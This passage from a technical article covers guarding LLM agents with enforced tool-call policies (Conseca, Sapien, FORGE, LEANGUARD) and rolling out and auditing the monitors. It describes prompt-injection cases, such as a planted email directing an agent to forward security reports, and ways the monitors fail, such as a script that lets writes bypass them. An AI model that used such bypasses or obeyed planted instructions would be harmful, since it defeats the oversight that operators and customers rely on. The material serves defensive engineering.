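The guards still helped. Zwerdling and colleagues ran the agent ten times on each of 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. With the guards, average success rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks in which all ten attempts succeeded rose from 5 to 11. Repeating the policy to the model before each action raised that number only to 6. But every task contains a request the agent should refuse, so guards that block too much would hardly lower the success rate. The results therefore don't show how many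 legitimate changes the guards would block, and the failed tests suggest it could be many.

Another weakness of the automatic tests is that they are based on the same interpretation of the document as the code. If the model wrongly applies the shop's $100 limit to each item, its tests will too, and the code will pass them. A manager could catch the mistake by reading the examples.

### Writing a policy for each task

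A personal assistant gets a different request every time, so no document covers its work. Conseca, a system by Tsai and Bagdasarian, has a model write a new policy for each request, as Progent does. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and information the developer trusts, such as file names and email addresses. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or files, so an instruction planted there can't change the policy. For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, which text patterns its arguments must match, and why. The developer can have the user approve the policy before the agent starts.

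In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to respond to urgent work emails. The policy allows a reply only if its subject contains the word "urgent", a condition the user never asked for. According to the policy's written explanation, replies can go only to known colleagues, but the enforced pattern accepts any address at the company. A user who relied on the explanation would therefore approve a slightly different policy from the one the software enforces.

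With Conseca, an agent completed an average of 12.0 out of 20 office tasks, compared with 14.0 without a policy. In a separate test, a planted email contained instructions to forward messages about security flaws. Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, while the unprotected agent also forwarded messages when the user had asked for something else. These are early results with only one planted email and an old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

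Conseca checks each action by itself and can't anticipate actions that depend on what the agent will read. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes both Conseca authors, addresses these two limits. Sapien works in two phases. In the generation phase, a model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, drafts a policy, and reviews the draft against a checklist. The policy describes the permitted sequences of calls and can refer to results the agent hasn't seen yet. For example, if the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions, and the refund's recipient and amount must come from that list.

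In the enforcement phase, ordinary code compares each call with the permitted sequences. A condition can also ask a language model a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email accurately summarises a document. The agent receives the policy at the start. When Sapien blocks a call, it shows the agent which argument failed and the condition's code.

In some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document. Sapien first allows the agent to fetch the list, and the model fills in the rest of the policy once the list arrives. An attacker who can edit the list can therefore influence the policy, although the user did ask the agent to do whatever was on it.

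### How often Sapien's policies were wrong

Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with a simpler policy that only lists the tools each task may use. They used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks across 32 applications. To measure missed violations, they assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and searched for any sequence of calls allowed by the policy that would achieve the attacker's goal.

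| Benchmark | Tasks completed with Sapien | Attacks the tool list allows | Attacks Sapien allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 1 to 5 fewer out of 97 than with no policy | 13.2% to 17.3% | 4.8% to 6.8% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Within 4% of the rate with no policy | 67.6% | 35.4% |

These are worst-case figures, so they aren't comparable with the attack success rates that other researchers measured on AgentDojo with real agents, which resist some attacks on their own. The table also doesn't show how much Sapien improves on Conseca, because the tool list is a weaker policy than Conseca's, which also restricts arguments.

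More than four-fifths of the attacks that Sapien allowed depended either on what a text meant, as when the agent put false statements in a file it was supposed to write, or on a user's decision to delegate to an untrusted document. Others got through because the model had written a looser policy than it could have. On Toolathlon, these made up 16% of the allowed attacks, and the policy often restricted a file's folder but not its name.

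Sapien also blocked calls when there was no attack. On AgentDojo it blocked 54 calls in 388 runs, and the agent followed only 17 of those with an allowed call. On Toolathlon it blocked 233 calls in 108 tasks, but the agent resolved 84% of these within one retry. The paper doesn't report how many of the blocks were false. Some may have stopped real mistakes by the agent, but others were plainly wrong. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, when the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

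### Whether to trust a generated policy

The case for generated policies is that they fit the task closely and save labour. If the user only wants a summary of the inbox, the policy can forbid all payments, which a fixed policy for a general assistant couldn't do. Tiffany and colleagues think current models write such policies well enough to give strong protection without a person writing or reviewing each one.

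Palumbo and colleagues object that nothing guarantees a generated policy expresses what the user meant, however strictly the software enforces it. They require the policy to be fixed before the agent runs, and accept that FORGE can't adapt to new kinds of task. Vague requests make the problem worse. If a user asks the agent to reply to Bob and the inbox contains emails from two Bobs, Sapien allows a reply to either, even if one of them is an attacker.

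For a personal assistant, an imperfect policy for each task is probably better than a fixed one that permits nearly everything. The shop would gain much less from per-task policies because its instruction is always to handle a ticket. The model would keep rewriting roughly the same policy and could make a new error each time. Generation is also slow, averaging 148 seconds per task on Toolathlon. The shop would do better to generate a draft once, have a manager correct it, and use it for every ticket.

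### Checking a policy before use

Palumbo and colleagues apply two checks to translated policies. Coverage means that every requirement in the document has a rule, and faithfulness means that every rule has a source in the document. The shop can add a search for conflicting rules and a set of regression tests, which rerun old cases after each change to the policy. Software can do part of each check:

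| Check | What a program can do | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | List the requirements that no rule cites | Whether the list is complete and each rule covers its whole requirement |
| Faithfulness | Flag rules that cite no passage | Whether the passage supports the rule |
| Conflicts and redundancy | Find a call that one rule allows and another denies, or a rule that never changes a verdict | Whether the overlap is deliberate |
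| Regression tests | Replay recorded paths and list the verdicts that changed | Which verdict is right |

FORGE's policies for tau2-bench contain no rule for the benchmark's limit of one tool call at a time, a gap that a coverage check would have found.

Rules A and B would both pass the first two checks, because each has a source in the handbook and the handbook's sentence has a rule. Only someone who knows the business can choose between them. To help, a solver like the one Progent uses to compare policies could search for a refund on which the two rules give different results. The manager could then decide, without reading any code, whether the customer with the cracked lamp should get $190 today.

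Conflicts often appear when someone changes one rule and forgets another. Suppose the shop once required approval for refunds above $200, and nobody removed that rule when the limit dropped to $100. The old rule is redundant at first, since the new one covers every refund above $200. Then the managers add the exception for damaged items to the $100 rule only. The old rule now blocks a $250 refund for a damaged coffee machine, even though the handbook allows it without approval. Programs can find many such cases before the policy goes into use, although Palumbo and colleagues caution that the analysis isn't always complete when rules refer to themselves.

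Some projects use formal proofs. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write the policy in Lean 4, a language in which software can verify proofs, and check every tool call against it. On tau2-bench, unprotected agents made at least 33 calls that violated the Lean version of the policy, and agents with LEANGUARD made none. These counts don't detect mistakes in translating the airline's or the shop's document into Lean, because they measure violations of the translated policy only.

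A proven rule can also receive wrong facts. *NOMOS* (2026) describes an earlier system, VeriGuard, which proves that its policy code meets a formal specification but relies on a language model to fill in the code's inputs at each check. In the shop, that model might wrongly record an item as damaged, and a correct rule would then allow the refund.

Regression tests can catch policy mistakes that look harmless when read, and Tripathi and colleagues include them in their method for repairing policies. The shop could save a few hundred execution paths, have a manager mark the right verdict for each refund, and replay them whenever a rule changes. It should add invented examples of rare cases, such as a refund of exactly $100 or an order with one damaged item. But if a new rule blocks the fifth step of a recorded path, the recording can't show what the agent would have done next, so the shop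 has to run the agent again.

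## Putting the layer into production and measuring it

A policy that passes its regression tests can still block good refunds once real tickets arrive, because the tests contain only cases that someone thought of. The shop can limit the damage by introducing the layer in four stages:

| Stage | What the shop measures | What should stop the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Replay recorded paths | Verdicts on actions a manager has already marked as right or wrong | A missed violation of a written rule, or a rule that never matches anything |
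| Shadow mode | Would-be blocks on live traffic, added delay, coverage | A false block that would recur every day, or effects that have no verdict |
| Enforce on 1% of customers | Task success, and what the agent does after a refusal | A drop in task success beyond the limit, or a blocked action that took effect anyway |
| Extend to everyone | Delay at full load, shared limits, the staff queue | A queue that grows faster than staff can clear it |

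A team should set its limits for acceptable results before it sees any, because people who have spent months on a policy tend to make excuses for bad results.

### What to count

The false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions that the layer stops, and the miss rate is the share of violations that it lets through. False blocks are fairly easy to count because reviewers can check every blocked action. Missed violations are scattered among the far more numerous allowed actions, so reviewers have to estimate them from a sample.

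Suppose the monitor flags 60 actions in a week and allows 50,000. Reviewers confirm that 40 of the flagged actions were violations. They also check a random sample of 1,000 allowed actions and find two violations. The best estimate is that the monitor missed 100 violations, so the 40 it caught were 29% of the total. Because this estimate is based on only two violations, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 360, and the monitor may have caught anywhere from 10% to 77% of violations.

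Task success is the share of tickets that the agent resolves correctly. Added delay needs at least two figures, the median and the 99th percentile (the delay that only one action in a hundred exceeds), because a monitor can be fast on most calls and very slow on a few. Coverage is the share of real effects, such as database writes, that have a matching verdict.

### Replaying recorded paths

Replaying recorded paths, as in the regression tests, is the safest way to find a bad rule because it affects no customers. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks in recorded runs but also flagged 29.3% of benign runs. A team that gets this result should fix its rules before continuing the rollout.

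When the monitor replays a past action, it needs the facts as they were at the time. If it replays last month's grinder refund against today's order database, it finds the order already refunded and blocks the refund as a duplicate.

A replay can also miss a bad rule if the recordings cover too few kinds of case. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate tau2-bench's airline policy into rules five times. Each time, they revised the rules until any remaining disagreements with a model judge over the recorded decisions were labelling errors. They then tested each policy five times on each of three new tasks. Two of the five policies matched the handwritten policy's perfect score, but another failed all five attempts at one task because it blocked a permitted cancellation.

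The faulty policy required an approved reason for every cancellation, but the airline requires one only if the customer is relying on travel insurance. All three attempted cancellations in the recordings were violations, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would have matched all three verdicts. The shop's recordings should therefore include, for each rule, a call that the rule should block and a similar call that it should allow.

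### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the monitor runs on live traffic and records its verdicts, but the layer doesn't act on them. PayPal uses shadow mode for new spending limits in its gateway for language models. This should keep a faulty limit from cutting off AI tools across the company, according to *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026). If the software fails to evaluate a spending rule, it denies the request when the rule is in force, but only logs the error when the rule is in shadow mode.

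*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes Uber's system for checking whether users' requests and an agent's replies fall within the agent's intended purpose. A language model drafts a list of permitted requests from the agent's code and product requirements. Uber then runs the system in shadow mode, where it observes live traffic without blocking anything, and adds legitimate requests that the draft missed.

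*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looked for repeated boilerplate in an agent's output. On the first day, it raised a false alarm about a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeat. The alarm would have recurred daily, but the developers corrected the rule the same day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. This is encouraging, but by the rule of three, 26 clean days are still consistent with false alarms on up to about one day in nine. They also provide no evidence that the monitor catches real faults, since it caught none.

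Comparing a new monitor with an old one can also be misleading. *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes Nous, a monitor that ran in shadow mode beside an existing set of rules for 30,204 calls over at least 11 days. The two agreed on 99.47% of them. But they would also agree if both allowed the same violation, and when violations are rare, a monitor that allowed everything would agree with the old rules almost all the time.

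Nous flagged 157 calls that the rules had allowed, and wrongly flagged four others. The system's developer reviewed a sample of the 157 and judged them real violations. The developer already knew Nous's verdicts, so the paper warns of confirmation bias.

The shop should count only the first would-be block in each run, because enforcement would have changed everything after it.

### Enforcing on a small share of traffic

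Shadow mode can't show how agents and customers respond to a refusal, so the next step is to enforce the policy for a few customers. The shop should pick these customers at random and apply the policy to all their tickets. If it chose calls at random instead, the layer might enforce the approval rule on one refund in a run and skip it on the next.

If the shop handles 100,000 tickets a day, 1% of its customers will send about 1,000 of them. Suppose the agent normally resolves 90% of tickets correctly, and the shop wants to detect a drop to 88% under enforcement. It needs about 2,000 tickets under enforcement for an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting them takes two days, though a full week is safer because weekend tickets may differ.

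This stage measures rare violations poorly. If one ticket in 10,000 contains an attack, the enforced group will receive an attack about every ten days. Staff should therefore submit test tickets with known violations, using invented customers and orders, and check that the layer blocks them.

But a slow rollout leaves the other 99% of customers' tickets unprotected for longer. If a rule is simple and breaking it would have serious consequences, such as never refunding more than the customer paid, the shop could reasonably move to full enforcement after a few clean days in shadow mode.

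Some problems appear only as the shop extends the policy to more customers. If 1% of customers produce 20 tickets a day that need a person, all of them will produce about 2,000. Agents will also compete more often for the same daily refund limit. The shop might expand from 1% of customers to 10% and then 50%, and keep the previous policy ready to restore. PayPal's gateway keeps the last working policy if an update fails to load, and refuses to start with an invalid one. Neither safeguard helps when a policy is valid but wrong, so someone also needs the authority to switch back quickly.

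### Measuring coverage

To find actions that bypassed the monitor, the shop has to compare the monitor's log with a record made at a lower level, such as the database's list of writes, because the monitor's log doesn't include them. The layer can attach an identifier to each call it allows, and the tool can store that identifier with the change it makes. A write counts as covered only if its identifier belongs to an "allow" verdict for the same order and amount, so that approval of a $40 refund can't cover a $400 one.

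Suppose the database records 10,000 writes from the agent's account in a day, and 9,940 have matching verdicts. Coverage is 99.4%. The shop then investigates the other 60 and finds three causes:

- A nightly stock update made 35 of the writes. It uses the same database account as the agent, but isn't part of the agent.
- The monitor allowed 19 of them, but a log server restarted and lost the verdicts.
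- A script made the remaining six. A developer had given it the database password months earlier, and the agent can start it without going through the monitor.

Excluding the stock update, the monitor checked 9,959 of 9,965 writes (99.94%). The shop should still treat the six unchecked writes as urgent. An attacker who discovers the script can use it as often as they like, so checking 99.94% of these writes doesn't mean the layer would check 99.94% of attacks.

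Other possible causes include a database repeating a write after a timeout and the layer failing open while the monitor is down. A write that matches a "block" verdict is the most serious finding, because it means blocking doesn't work.

The database also has no record of emails, so the shop needs to repeat the comparison with the email provider's list of sent messages and the payment service's list of refunds.

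### Why fast decisions can still slow a task

A rule engine usually takes very little time to check an action. With 32 agents running at once on tau2-bench's airline tasks, the median decision in FORGE took 0.19 milliseconds at the server. It took 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side, which includes sending the request and processing the reply. Ten such checks would add about 7 milliseconds to an airline run, which took 67 seconds on average without FORGE.

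FORGE made about 24,000 decisions a second when Palumbo and colleagues replayed recorded requests. The test repeated the same 998 requests and didn't update the event graph, so a live system would probably make fewer.

PayPal's gateway, which controls which models people may use but doesn't check tool calls, added a median of 4 milliseconds of latency and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. PayPal measured this itself in a test with a simulated model provider. ActPlane's checks in the kernel also added little overhead.

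Whole tasks can slow down much more, because an agent has to call the model again after a refusal. On AgentDojo, FORGE's provenance rules raised the median running time by about 6% and the mean by 30%, from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds. Only a third of the runs (1,726 of 5,230) included a refusal, so the median mostly reflects runs without one. If refusals caused the entire increase in the mean, they added about 5.4 seconds to each affected run, nearly doubling its length. With the FIDES-style labels, 58% of runs included a refusal and the mean was 10.18 seconds.

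To make its agent faster, the shop should therefore reduce avoidable refusals before it tries to speed up the monitor.

### When the model, a tool or the prompt changes

A new model doesn't change what a written rule permits, but it may change how often the rule blocks the agent. If the new model tends to attempt refunds before requesting approval, refusals will rise even though every verdict is correct. Removing the refund rules from the system prompt could have the same effect.

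A change to a tool can stop a rule from working. If a developer renames the refund tool's `amount` argument to `total`, a rule that blocks refunds when `amount` is above 100 may never match, and the agent could refund $900 without approval. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about the format of messages or results can disable a rule without producing an error. The shop should get an alert when a rule that normally blocks 30 calls a day suddenly blocks none.

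Learned profiles are more fragile because they describe how a particular version of the agent behaves. A new model may use the same tools in a different order and set off thousands of alarms. The team then has to record and check new runs.

Pal and colleagues note that changes to prompts, tools and data sources also make a written description of an agent's purpose out of date.

A detector that retrains itself needs a test before each release. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production system that trains each new version on all the examples it has kept. A version goes live only if its F1 score is high enough. One that falls short can get more training but must then pass the same test. Operators should also set a minimum score for each kind of violation, since a good overall score could hide a sharp drop in one of them.

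After any of these changes, the shop should repeat the replay and run in shadow mode again for at least a short period. A supplier may also update a model or service without notice, so it makes sense to keep submitting the test tickets every day.

### Switching parts of the layer off

If the shop combines several defences, a good overall result doesn't show which of them are doing the work. The shop can find out by running the same tests with different parts switched off, using simulated payments and email. Palumbo and colleagues did this on AgentDojo with FORGE's provenance rules and the repetition of the user's request:

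| Defences switched on | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25.2% | 79.0% | 56.9% |
| Repeated request | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Provenance rules | 1.7% | 57.3% | 49.4% |
| Both | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The provenance rules provide most of the security. With those rules on, repeating the request prevents few additional attacks, but it raises the share of tasks completed under attack from 49.4% to 63.8%. A team that measured only attack success might have removed the repeated request as redundant.

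Removing one part at a time can also make two useful defences look worthless. If a rule and a model judge both stop the same bad refund, the refund is still blocked when either one is removed, but it goes through when both are. The shop should also test each part alone.

### What a decision log must contain

An auditor who wants to reproduce a verdict needs everything that the monitor used to reach it. For the $140 grinder refund, the record might look like this:

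```
time       2026-10-07 14:02:11.482
call_id    c-88213
agent      refund-agent, version 41
call       issue_refund(order 5498, 140.00, USD)
state      verified = true
           approval = (5498, 140.00), by supervisor 12
           total_refunded = 0
facts      amount_paid = 140.00, read from order database at 14:02:11.479
policy     refund-policy, version 17; engine version 3.2
verdict    allow
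effect     payment reference p-60412
```

The auditor can load version 17 of the policy, supply the recorded call, state and facts, and check that the result is "allow". This works only if the shop keeps its old policies and engine versions, and if the log stores the values themselves. If the log contained only a link to the order, the auditor would see the order as it is today, with the refund already on it.

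For a model judge, the log should record the judge's version, instructions, input and verdict. An auditor may not be able to reproduce the verdict, but can still check what information the judge received and whether the layer followed the verdict.

Decision logs contain personal data, so the shop should record the facts the rules use and leave out the rest of the customer's file. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, because an attacker could use that access to erase evidence.

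### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review lists credit assessment, employment and education among the uses that Annex III covers. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that decides whether customers may buy on credit could be.

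- Logging: high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs have to help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring after release. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act doesn't specify exactly which data to record.
- Human oversight: the European Commission's *Article 26* says that organisations using a high-risk system must have competent people oversee it. An approval button may not be enough. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer who faces a wall of information under time pressure may only be a rubber stamp.
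- Monitoring: organisations that use these systems must monitor how they operate, report risks and incidents, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The company that provides the system needs its own plan for monitoring it after release.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The date in older papers, including the one by Kaptein and colleagues, is August 2026. The new dates cover the part of the Act with the duties on logging, oversight and monitoring by users. The provider's monitoring plan falls under Article 72, in a different part, so providers should check its date separately. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template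 for that plan by 2 September 2027.

The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A company therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to record changes to its systems.

A financial institution meets the Act's monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, according to the passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A bank using an agent for credit decisions could therefore build on its existing controls, but the duty to keep logs is in a separate paragraph of the Act.

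### Figures from live deployments

Companies run these systems at scale, but most of the published figures come from the companies themselves. PayPal reports that its gateway serves more than 12,000 developers and handles about 200 billion tokens a day, with 99.999% availability. Those figures show that a central checkpoint can handle heavy traffic, but they don't measure how many bad actions it stops.

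Uber reports very low rates of false blocks and missed violations in production. Pal and colleagues' more specific results come from their own benchmark, where Persona Guardrail approved 4.7% of the cases it should have blocked, compared with 25.0% for a general language-model check. Persona Guardrail doesn't inspect the agent's intermediate actions, so it could miss an improper refund if the conversation looked normal.

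*Owner-Harm* reports no problems after Nous went from shadow mode to blocking calls, but this again is based on the developers' own observations. The figures for Claude Code and Codex in ordinary use also come from their developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Outside firms have tested Anthropic's judge, but with synthetic attacks instead of live traffic.

None of these is an independent measurement of a live deployment, although one may exist. To measure one, an outside auditor could draw random samples of allowed and blocked actions from a company's logs and mark each as legitimate or not without seeing whether the monitor had allowed it. The auditor would also need the database and network records, because the company's decision log wouldn't include actions that bypassed the monitor.
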